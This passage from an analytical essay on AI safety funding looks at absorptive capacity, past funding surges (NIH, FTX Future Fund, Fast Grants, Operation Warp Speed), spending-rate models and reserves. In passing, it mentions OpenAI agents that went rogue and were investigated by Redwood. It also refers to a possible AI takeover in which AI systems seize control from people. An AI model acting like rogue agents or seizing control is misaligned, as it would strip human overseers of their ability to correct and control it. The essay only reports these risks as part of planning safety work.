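That leaves roughly $140–190 million for higher pay, computing and other costs. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money for both computing and salaries, and Berger wrote in the letter that it expected to help other safety organisations offer more competitive pay. If each of the 1,100 people counted in 2025 cost $50,000 more, the total would be $55 million. Much of the rest would then be for computing, which is plausible if several organisations now run large experiments. But no public figures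 separate computing from salaries across the field.

Whether this counts as absorption depends on what the money buys. Accounts record both computing and pay rises as money spent, but extra computing can help the same people produce more research, while a pay rise for a researcher who would have stayed anyway does not add any.

Some of the gap may come from undercounting. The technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but McAleese's technical list contains only about 70 organisations, so many grants probably went to individuals, university groups and others that he didn't count. If the field had 2,200 people in 2025 and grew at the same rate, it would have gained 550–880 people in 2026. At $300,000 each, they would cost $165–265 million, which could account for most or nearly all of the increase in spending. Philanthropists would pay less than this, because they don't fund that many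 of the new staff and because many university researchers, particularly students, cost less than $300,000 a year.

Money committed to AI safety clearly grew faster than the number of people working in the field, but money spent outgrew it by much less, or possibly hardly at all. American nonprofits have to report their yearly spending and number of employees in public tax filings, which usually appear many months after the year ends. Most filings for 2026 will appear in the second half of 2027, when funders with a three-year horizon will already have decided how to spend a large part of their money.

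## What earlier funding surges in science, aid and philanthropy show

Researchers have measured what some past funding surges in other fields achieved. None is a close match for AI safety, but several ran into the same shortage of experienced people.

### The doubling of the NIH budget, 1998–2003

Congress raised the yearly budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of roughly 14% a year. After inflation the rise was 66% or 76%, depending on the price index. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level in real terms.

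Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, looked at what this did to researchers. Their figures for the NIH's main grants to individual scientists show how quickly conditions worsened:

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
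| Applications from previously funded scientists | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Scientists who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals, which lowered everyone's chances further. Winning a new award took an average of 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 by 2007. Writing the extra proposals also left scientists less time to review each other's.

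The doubling hurt young researchers most. Laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers with a PhD in temporary jobs), while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. The postdocs then had to compete for about the same number of independent posts as before.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model that economists normally use for factories and machines. The number of researchers this year is last year's number, minus those who left, plus new entrants. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs five entrants a year to stay level. To reach 200 in five years, it has to take in about 27 a year. After that, ten a year are enough to replace the leavers, so openings fall by 63% even without a budget cut. If the field doubles over ten years instead, it needs about 17 entrants a year, and openings later fall by 43%.

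They also assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of growth, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. On that assumption, expanding a field gradually causes the least disruption.

It is hard to tell what doubling the NIH budget achieved. The number of American biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no visible jump. One study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed, and found that winning raised their output only a little. But paper counts ignore quality, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. Part of the money went into larger grants. From 1997 to 2003, the average new award grew by 59% in dollar terms, while the number of new awards grew by 30%.

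AI safety resembles the NIH case in that it can add junior researchers much faster than people to lead them, and a single funder supplies a large part of the money. It is also growing faster, since Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled in one year. The aftermath of a surge would probably be milder, because many technical safety researchers could find well-paid work elsewhere in AI. A funder who is sure that transformative AI is three years away has little reason to worry about a glut of junior researchers in year six, but if the funder is wrong about the date, the field will still have to deal with that glut.

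### Research money that goes into pay

Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes to salaries. If higher pay attracts few additional scientists in the short run, more government spending on research mostly raises the pay of existing scientists.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. Take a field with 1,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, so that total pay is $200 million. Then let the money available for salaries rise by half, to $300 million:

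| Elasticity of supply (illustrative) | Researchers | Pay per researcher | Increase in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,084 | $277,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1,145 | $262,000 | 14% |
| 2 | 1,310 | $229,000 | 31% |

Now suppose that the government and private companies each funded 500 of the original researchers, and that all the new money comes from the government. With an elasticity of 0.5, the government then funds 763 researchers. The companies' budget hasn't changed but salaries have risen, so they can afford only 382. If the government counted only its own grantees, it would find 263 more researchers, although the country had gained only 145.

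Goolsbee tested the idea with survey data on the earnings of scientists and engineers. Government research spending raised their pay significantly, most of all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a newspaper-style column by Postrel about the same research, reports that civil, chemical, mining and industrial engineers, who did little defence work, didn't get these raises. A general rise in engineers' pay therefore can't explain the result.

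Other researchers find that public research money brings in private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), a think tank's case for more government spending, cites a study in which each extra dollar of publicly funded research led to 27 cents of private research. The two effects can both be real, because companies lose staff to higher pay straight away and gain later, when they can build on what the publicly funded scientists discovered. A funder with little time would therefore cause the full staff losses, but the gains might come too late.

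The supply of researchers also responds more to funding over longer periods. Freeman and Van Reenen expect higher pay to draw more talent into science eventually, and much of the increase in postdocs during the NIH doubling came from abroad. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) criticises American policy for paying companies to employ more scientists without checking whether universities could train them. Funding training avoids that mistake, but training researchers takes time.

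For AI safety, the size of the wage effect depends on whom the money is meant to hire. Safety nonprofits employ a tiny share of the world's software engineers, so they could hire several hundred more without changing the going rate, which AI companies have already pushed up. But the number of people who can lead a safety research team will hardly rise within a year, whatever the salary. Goolsbee's result is therefore most worrying for hiring senior staff, whom the field lacks most.

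### Foreign aid and the point where more stops helping

Development economists have tried to measure absorptive capacity directly. They don't study one surge. They compare many countries over several decades, usually by asking how aid as a share of national income relates to economic growth. To allow for diminishing returns, they often fit a curve of this form:

Growth = other factors + b × A − c × A²

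Here A is aid as a percentage of national income. Growth rises with aid until A reaches b/(2c), and beyond that point more aid lowers it. With invented values of 0.3 for b and 0.01 for c, the turning point would be 15% of national income. Aid would add 2.25 percentage points to growth at that level and 2 points at 20%. So a country can be well past the turning point and still benefit a lot from aid as a whole.

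The turning point is very sensitive to c. If c were 0.006, the turning point would be at 25% of national income instead of 15%. Few countries receive that much aid, and most of those are small, poor or recovering from a war, so a few unusual countries can determine the estimate. Published estimates of the turning point differ widely.

Economists also disagree about whether these curves show the effect of aid at all. Donors often send more when a country is in trouble, so a drought or a war can both raise aid and lower growth, which makes the aid look harmful. Economists have tried to correct for this, but their results often depend on the sample. For example, Craig Burnside and David Dollar reported in 2000 that aid raised growth in countries with good economic policies, but the result no longer held up when William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman added more years and countries to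 the same analysis.

The mechanism behind the turning point does apply to AI safety. A finance ministry's few capable officials can spend their whole week meeting donors, much as a small research group's senior people can spend their time on new hires and grant reports. But funders can start new AI safety organisations alongside the existing ones, whereas a country has only one government. AI safety also has no single outcome comparable to economic growth, which every country already measures. The aid studies are a reason to expect a limit in AI safety, but they don't help estimate where it is.

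### The FTX Future Fund, 2022

The FTX Future Fund is the closest case in subject matter, because it gave some of its money to AI safety. It launched in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. About four months later, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

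It was deliberately testing several ways to give money away quickly:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors with their own budgets | 168 | $31m | $185,000 |
| Open call, over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26–27m | about $380,000 |
| Projects found by staff | 25 | $73m | $2.9m |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked the grants they proposed mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. But by June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

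The open call did worse than the staff had hoped. They decided most applications within about two weeks, but the work took them twice as long as planned, mostly because of borderline cases. They had wanted technology founders from outside their circle to propose new projects, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working in these areas or from the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. One reader pointed out that the call was open for only three weeks, which gave an outsider with a full-time job very little time to plan an organisation. The disappointing response is therefore weak evidence that such founders don't exist.

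Regrantors quickly found many small projects, but staff placed more than half of the money through just 25 large grants and investments. For a funder that wants to place billions, this is probably the most useful number in the update.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, followed some of the grantees. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge in October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left on 1 February.

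People who had already received their money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law lets a court order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. About a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million contacted one lawyer, who told Howcroft that none of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand. But FTX had two years to bring a claim, so recipients couldn't safely spend the money.

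The damage also reached people who had never applied to the fund. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most new grants for work on the long-term future but honoured existing commitments. When it lifted the pause, it ranked its past grants in tiers and worked out how far down the list it could afford to go, according to its *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, also became more selective. It estimated in *April 2023* (2023) that 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have missed its new bar.

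Some of the stranded grantees had changed careers. The Future Fund had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, including one that led a law graduate to choose biosecurity policy over a law firm. Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees affected by the collapse plan their careers. That is about 0.6% of the $132 million, but it excludes the ordinary grants Open Philanthropy used to rescue organisations.

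Two organisations had been more cautious. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reports that Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, and the research organisation MITRE turned down money from the fund. Our World in Data did so after checking the donor. Neither would give its reasons, so it isn't clear whether they had noticed anything wrong with FTX's finances.

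AI safety once again depends on a few very large fortunes. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, compares this situation with FTX. The comparison is only partly fair, because Bankman-Fried's fortune rested on fraud. A large fall in AI share prices is more likely than a total loss within a week like FTX's, and AI companies might then be hiring fewer of the people who lost their grants.

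How a donor pays strongly affects how long a nonprofit can keep operating if the donor fails. Suppose a donor promises a nonprofit $10 million a year for three years but fails after 11 months. The nonprofit would have one month of money left if the donor paid yearly, but 25 months if the donor paid everything at the start, unless a court ordered it to return the money. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a cheaper protection for universities, which is to add money for a reserve to each grant. An extra 10% a year would give the nonprofit about three and a half months of reserves after three years.

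### Two fast successes in 2020

Fast Grants, a private programme for Covid-19 research, went from idea to launch in about ten days. During 2020 it raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants. Scientists could fill in the application form in under half an hour, and the first applicants had a decision within 48 hours, according to the organisers' *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021). The NIH told applicants to expect to wait 200 to 600 days.

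The programme needed little labour. Twenty reviewers spent perhaps 20–40 hours each on more than 6,000 applications, an average of four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each application that won a grant, so most of the unsuccessful ones must have taken even less time. Four part-time staff did the rest of the work.

This was possible because Fast Grants only accepted applications from scientists who ran their own laboratories and were already working on Covid-19. They had staff, equipment, a university to handle the money and a record that a reviewer could check in minutes, so Fast Grants didn't have to find a founder or wait for anyone to hire.

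In a survey of the recipients, 64% said that the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said that the grant sped it up by a few months. Grateful recipients may exaggerate, and the organisers suspect that most would have found money eventually. Their best guess is that the grants brought forward some important work by about six months. One team showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. But the programme didn't affect how soon vaccines arrived. Few of the drug trials it paid for took place, typically because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them, so the delay moved from funding to approval.

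Government agencies were quickest where they already had ways to fund research quickly. The Institute for Progress found that the National Science Foundation made its pandemic grants largely through two existing programmes that can skip outside peer review. These programmes usually pay out in less than a month, while a typical federal science grant takes 9–12 months.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, was hundreds of times larger than Fast Grants. The government announced it in May 2020 and had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Two of its six vaccines received emergency authorisation that December, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

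Money sped up vaccine development mainly by letting companies carry out steps at the same time. Normally a company waits for one trial to succeed before it pays for the next, and builds up manufacturing last. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies overlapped their trials and started large-scale production before they knew whether a vaccine worked. The government carried much of the financial risk and funded three vaccine technologies in case one failed.

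It also chose companies that were far along. A candidate vaccine needed strong early data, a realistic chance of starting a large trial between July and November 2020, and a method that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Scientists had already studied messenger RNA and coronaviruses for decades, and work funded by three NIH grants made before 2020 had produced a stable form of the protein that both authorised vaccines used.

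Even with $13 billion, the programme faced delays where it had to build capacity. It aimed for 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Too few factories were suitable, and some supplies that used to ship within a week took 4–12 weeks. Officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own.

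AI safety funders could copy the parallel approach, for example by backing several research methods at once and paying for computing and hiring before any method has been shown to work. But they may not learn in time which methods worked. A vaccine trial shows within months whether fewer vaccinated people fall ill, and both authorised vaccines were about 95% effective. Researchers have no comparable trial for whether a very capable AI system is safe.

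### Which harms of haste actually occurred

Critics of rapid funding predict many kinds of damage. The cases support some of these predictions much better than others:

| Predicted harm | Observed or feared |
|---|---|
| Higher pay instead of more research | Observed in American research spending |
| More junior researchers than the field can later support | Observed after the NIH doubling |
| Stranded grantees when a donor fails | Observed after FTX's collapse |
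| Weaker projects | Observed in the NIH's 2009 stimulus grants |
| Money going to familiar people | Observed, though haste may not be the cause |
| Funders copying one another | Feared |
| Polished proposals beating better ones | Feared |
| Hasty grants that do serious damage | Feared |

The FTX Future Fund favoured people it knew. Fortune (2022) points to $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, where the fund's chief executive and one of its advisers were also advisers. Together, these grants made up 22% of the money the fund had awarded by June. At the launch, a reader of its *Announcing the Future Fund* had warned that well-funded institutions might attract more money. But the fund's staff would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects its regrantors chose, so a fast process can also reach strangers if enough different people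 make the decisions.

Both fast and slow funders favour familiar people, and none of these cases shows that speed makes this worse. Fast Grants gave no weight to a university's reputation, but a large share of its money still went to scientists at the top 20 institutions. Many of those scientists had little or no other funding for the work, so the reviewers were hardly following other funders. At the NIH, the success rate of first-time applicants stayed at a little over a fifth while its budget doubled. Established scientists did much better, but they had done so since at least 1980.

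There is even less evidence for the worry about polish. The Future Fund's staff complained that many proposals were vague or twisted to fit its stated interests, and said they would rather see a first draft or a prototype than an abstract plan. Fast Grants' application form was so short that applicants had little room for polish. At the NIH, polishing mattered more when money was tight. Among first-time winners, the share who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007, as reviewers sent more proposals back for revision. That share had been falling since 1980, but it fell faster once the budget stopped growing.

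Standards are harder to judge. The best evidence is still that the NIH's 2009 stimulus grants did worse on average than its regular ones. Any funder with more money and the same applicants would probably see this result, however carefully it read the proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund's 28% has the same explanation, since a sensible funder accepts weaker projects when money is plentiful and rejects them when money is short.

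Funders becoming less careful would be more worrying than funders accepting weaker projects, and nobody has measured this well. The Future Fund's staff thought they would have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. They had planned a proper review of the programme after its six-month trial, but FTX failed within weeks of the trial's end. The organisers of Fast Grants doubted that more time would have changed many of their decisions, but they didn't test this either.

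The Future Fund saw few proposals that looked harmful. Its staff rejected a few regrants for that reason and admitted that they may have turned down good projects as a result. The greatest harm associated with the fund came from its donor, and reading proposals more carefully would not have prevented it.

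## How fast funders should spend if AI may arrive soon

Operation Warp Speed had $13 billion and still had to wait for factories and quality-control staff. A sceptic can make a similar argument about AI safety:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Useful safety work needs experienced supervisors, working teams and outside trust, all of which take years to build.
3. Money can't speed this up much.
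4. So if AI arrives that soon, extra money is worth little.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers a case in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027. It argues that AI safety would then probably be short of talent rather than money, because few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in time.

### How likely is an early date?

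Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the argument covers only some of the cases a funder has to plan for. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading forecaster with short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then, and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

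On Ord's numbers, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. For a funder who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60%, the same project would keep only 40%. Opinion has moved toward earlier arrival since March, and Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did.

### Work that can start now

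Some useful work needs no new supervisors or institutions. The UK AI Security Institute took six days to publish its findings on Mythos, and Redwood could investigate OpenAI's rogue agents at short notice. According to Forethought's note, detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. The sceptic can answer that only a few thousand people can do such work, so it can't absorb tens of billions.

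Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that politics can absorb large sums. It puts spending on the 2026 American election at $20 billion, and argues that having wise leaders in office at the critical time would be extremely valuable. Election campaigns can spend money within months. But American charities can't legally support candidates, so money already in a foundation or donor-advised fund can't be used this way. Large donations of AI money might also turn voters against the candidates they support.

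Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme. That is about 14 times what Manifund had granted this year by November. A donor could transfer the money in a day, but the regrantors would need much longer to find enough good projects.

Whether money can shorten lead times depends a lot on AI itself. AI systems that fully replace human staff would remove the hiring problem, as Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research make progress extremely fast). A funder could then employ as many copies of a capable system as they could pay for, without recruiting or training.

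This is the best reply to the sceptic, but it is weakest if AI arrives very soon. According to Forethought's note, a long period of usable, controlled AI labour is to be expected mainly if progress is slower, which is more likely if AI arrives later. MacAskill also worries that philanthropists may have to learn large-scale giving through one real project after another, a process that AI thinking can't speed up. AI workers could make a software project enormously faster, but a new inspection body would still have to persuade governments to trust it.

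### What an extra dollar is worth

Even if a dollar buys less work when AI arrives soon, it may still do more good, because each piece of work may matter more. According to Forethought's note, an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is more likely if progress is fast. Governments and other donors would also have done less by then to prevent one. If someone finds a serious flaw in 2028, perhaps nobody else would have found it in time, whereas by 2036 a government agency might have found it anyway.

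Timing could also affect how valuable the future is if people avoid a takeover. The note's two researchers estimated that, in that case, the future would be worth 29% or 54% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because they thought a small group would be more likely to seize power in a very fast transition. Many of their inputs were guesses.

The table below combines these effects, using 40% for the difference in the value of the future:

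| Effect of $1 million (illustrative) | AI in two years | AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work finished in time | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Risk reduced by each unit | 4 | 1 |
| Value of the future it protects | 1 | 1.4 |
| All three multiplied | 4 | 4.2 |

The money reduces risk by almost the same amount in both cases, although it buys only a third as much work if AI arrives in two years. This assumes that each unit of work reduces risk four times as much in the two-year case as in the ten-year case. If it reduced risk only twice as much, the money would reduce risk by about half as much. At eight times, it would reduce risk by nearly twice as much. Nobody has a good estimate of this ratio. A funder would also have to multiply the risk reduction in each case by the probability that AI arrives on that date.

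Forethought's note concludes that experienced people who can start now should focus on early arrival dates for transformative AI, and funders on dates closer to 2035. The advice to funders seems right for someone with $20 billion to give away, but not for most donors today. Much of a very large sum may achieve little in two years, but the next million dollars can still do a lot if it goes to a strong team that needs it.

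### Giving before the new money arrives

Coefficient Giving is spending early because organisations need time to expand, hire and plan. Smaller donors have another reason to give early, because their money can achieve more before larger donations arrive. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman imagined that other people would give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If Kaufman had $200,000 and gave half of it this year, giving the other half this year too would add 9% to the charity's budget, while waiting would add only 1% to next year's. If useful work rises with the square root of spending, an extra dollar does about three times as much this year as next year. Early money can also help the charity prepare to use the $10 million well.

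Kaufman and his wife had given half since 2014, and drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025, according to *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*.

Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail or take a long time to list, or that its employees might want to fund other things. The company has since listed, about seven months earlier than a prediction market then expected. Most employees still can't sell their shares until spring 2027, so existing donors have only a few months to give before the employees' money arrives. If the employees then choose other causes, people who gave early will have lost little. *We need unhobbled donors* also argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, and that only existing donors can give in time.

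That is mostly right, but a donor who has spent everything can't rescue a good organisation if AI share prices fall. Promising multi-year support would let the organisation hire now without the donor spending everything at once, provided the donor keeps the promised money aside.

### Ord on the timing of work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to work later is what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people can't see clearly far in advance which risk will matter or how to reduce it. They may spend ten years on the wrong problem, or on something mainstream researchers would have done anyway.

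Other kinds of work are more valuable early. It is better to correct a wrong strategy sooner, and training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

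Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on strategy, training and growth, and doing more research on specific risks later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Some early research was still worthwhile if it helped people choose a direction or gave the field academic credibility.

The surveys Ord used put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. For a funder who now expects transformative AI in two to ten years, the same reasoning favours spending much more on direct research, because the systems researchers want to make safe would be more like those they can already study, and recruits would have less time to recruit others.

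Waiting can still be better if people are learning quickly. Suppose research that starts now has a 30% chance of addressing the right problem, and research that starts in two years would have a 60% chance. Waiting is better only if the later research has more than a 50% chance of finishing in time. In *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one contributor expected that after a couple of years people would probably know much more about which projects to choose, but would no longer have time to do them.

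### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

The model that Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022 calculates how fast a fund for AI safety should spend. Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money. Each year the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change like this:

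Change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

Change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here r is the return on invested money, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c falls as more people compete to influence the same developers. The exponents on spending give diminishing returns. The last terms represent research going out of date and influence fading. Existing influence makes further influence cheaper, for example because a trusted adviser meets more decision-makers.

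Research and influence combine into one measure of preparedness, S. The chance of success if AI arrives in a given year is:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve with midpoint S₀ and steepness k. Extra preparation helps most near the midpoint and does little when the field is far behind or nearly ready. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all possible arrival dates.

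The best plans spent these shares of the fund each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | 50% chance of AI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3% a year. The best plan did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year in the medium case with a 2030 date, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a 2050 date.

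If the problem is hard and AI is probably far away, a fund can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If AI arrives soon, there is no time for that. Weaker diminishing returns also favour faster spending. When Cook raised the exponents on spending to 0.45 for research and 0.3 for influence, the best plan was to spend more each year, because large yearly budgets bought more.

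The model's inputs are out of date. Cook started with $4 billion for AI safety, based on about $32 billion for the effective altruism movement as a whole. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt 18 days after the model came out. The model also assumes that money grows smoothly, and it leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness.

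One of their tests is still useful for thinking about the new fortunes. When they multiplied the starting money by ten, the best plan spent a much larger share each year, and the modelled chance of success roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.67, even with strongly diminishing returns.

Cook later reran the model with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate fell to 4–6% a year, and the best plan with a single rate change was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. So the 35% figure suits a funder who already believes that AI is close and safety is hard, but it is far too high as a general rule.

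In Cook and Corlouer's second model, which tracks the field's people, skills and trust, use of these resources peaks after the single most likely arrival date for transformative AI, because they are still growing fast. One reader wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. This timing can make sense if AI is likely to arrive later than that date, but a funder with short timelines shouldn't copy it.

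### How much to hold in reserve

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. A donor with $10 billion would give $500 million over about three years under MacAskill's estimate and $3–5 billion under Manifund's.

MacAskill and Davidson expect a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously to earn perhaps 10 to 100 times their money by investing it. The donor could then hire AI workers during the intelligence explosion, when those workers might do far more good per dollar than people can today. Manifund replies that most future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth would grow just as fast. A donor who gives $1 billion of this year's $2 billion supplies half the money. If everyone's wealth grew tenfold, the same donor would later give $10 billion, or about 1%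 of a yearly total of about $1 trillion.

Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of total spending. If the work done rises with the square root of spending instead, giving now has a smaller advantage but still does about 2.6 times as much as giving later. This calculation leaves out any improvement over time in what money can buy, which is MacAskill's main reason for wanting to wait.

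MacAskill and Manifund disagree less about new organisations. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now is often to help people give more, and give it better, at the critical time. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants already do this, because they help organisations grow and teach donors what works. MacAskill's case is also much weaker for small donors.

The right size for a reserve depends on how much research an extra dollar can buy in the final months. If Cook's exponent of 0.05 for research in that period is right, a reserve a tenth as large would still produce about 89% as much research, so a small reserve is enough. If funders could instead buy almost unlimited good research from AI systems, the exponent would be close to 1, and a reserve ten times as large would produce nearly ten times as much research. Evidence that AI agents can do safety research with little human checking would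 be a good reason to save more.

A reserve also has to be usable. When Cook and Corlouer allowed for a final six-month warning period, they assumed the funder could spend only 10% of the money during that time, because transactions are slow, some assets are hard to sell, and the funder might doubt that the warning was real. A funder can prepare by keeping part of the reserve in cash and agreeing in advance who may approve a large payment. Contracts for computing would also help, if suppliers will sign them. Money meant for later dates should not all be invested in today's leading AI companies, since they are more likely to lose value or fall behind on longer timelines, according to Forethought's note.

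### Existing grantees or new ones

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his March letter that giving more to existing grantees and creating new ones both take up the time of the same few grantmakers. New organisations need far more of that time per dollar at first, but in Coefficient Giving's experience they can add more capacity and impact later.

The usual way of comparing grants can hide this advantage. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make the last dollar spent in each of its funds do the same amount of good. This works well for existing proposals, but nobody can rank an organisation that hasn't been founded yet. Someone who looked only for the best use of the next dollar might never have recruited the founders behind many of Coefficient Giving's best grants.

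The letter also mentions the risk that a funder who designs organisations will start treating grantees as subcontractors, even though grantees often know the problem better. That would be especially harmful in AI safety, where one funder already has so much influence.

Berger let different teams make different choices for 2026. With a two-year deadline, it is generally better to fund existing grantees, but the choice also depends on who is available. An experienced team that wants to leave an AI company together may still be worth funding, while a first-time founder would probably do more good inside an existing organisation.

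### When to lower the funding bar

A funder should compare a grant now with the best use of the same money later. Suppose a dollar saved for two years would buy 0.8 units of useful work, but there is a 30% chance that AI arrives before anyone can spend it. The saved dollar is then worth 0.56 units (0.7 × 0.8), and the funder should accept any grant that buys more than that per dollar. If the chance rises to 60%, the threshold falls to 0.32 units.

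Other donors are expected to arrive, which is also a reason to lower the bar now. If they double the field's spending and capacity stays the same, an extra dollar will be worth about 29% less under the square-root rule. With the 30% chance of early AI, the bar would fall from 0.56 to about 0.40.

Lowering the funding bar makes less sense if the extra grants use up something scarcer than money. If a mediocre project takes a day a week of a leading researcher's time, the field may lose more from that than from the grant money spent. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. This can be sensible when staff time is short, but the shortage is also a reason to send those proposals to other funders.

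Under Berger's rule of equal returns, funders who support several causes also shouldn't give AI safety another million dollars if the same money would do more good against malaria. A close deadline may justify accepting projects that will probably fail, but not projects likely to do harm, because those would be bad grants even if the money were free.

### One budget for two possible dates

Coefficient Giving has a separate AI Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. The other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across different arrival dates. This seems a good arrangement, because a grantmaker who has to plan for every possible arrival date will find it hard to drop slow projects.

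A smaller funder has to make the same choices within one budget. Suppose a funder has $500 million for AI safety. The amounts below are rough judgements that ignore investment returns:

| Use of the money | AI in two years | AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging well-run organisations | $150m | $100m |
| Computing and AI agents | $150m | $25m |
| Experienced outsiders and research managers | $75m | $50m |
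| New organisations | $50m | $125m |
| Training researchers and mentors | $15m | $75m |
| Grantmakers and reviews of past grants | $10m | $25m |
| Reserve | $50m | $100m |
| Total | $500m | $500m |

With two years left, the funder would try to get most of the $450 million outside the reserve to grantees by summer 2027. At $300,000 per person a year, the $150 million for existing organisations would pay for 250 people for two years, equal to about a sixth of the field's present size. Adding that many people would already be hard to manage, so the plan sets aside another $150 million for computing and AI agents. The $50 million for new organisations would go to teams that have worked together before.

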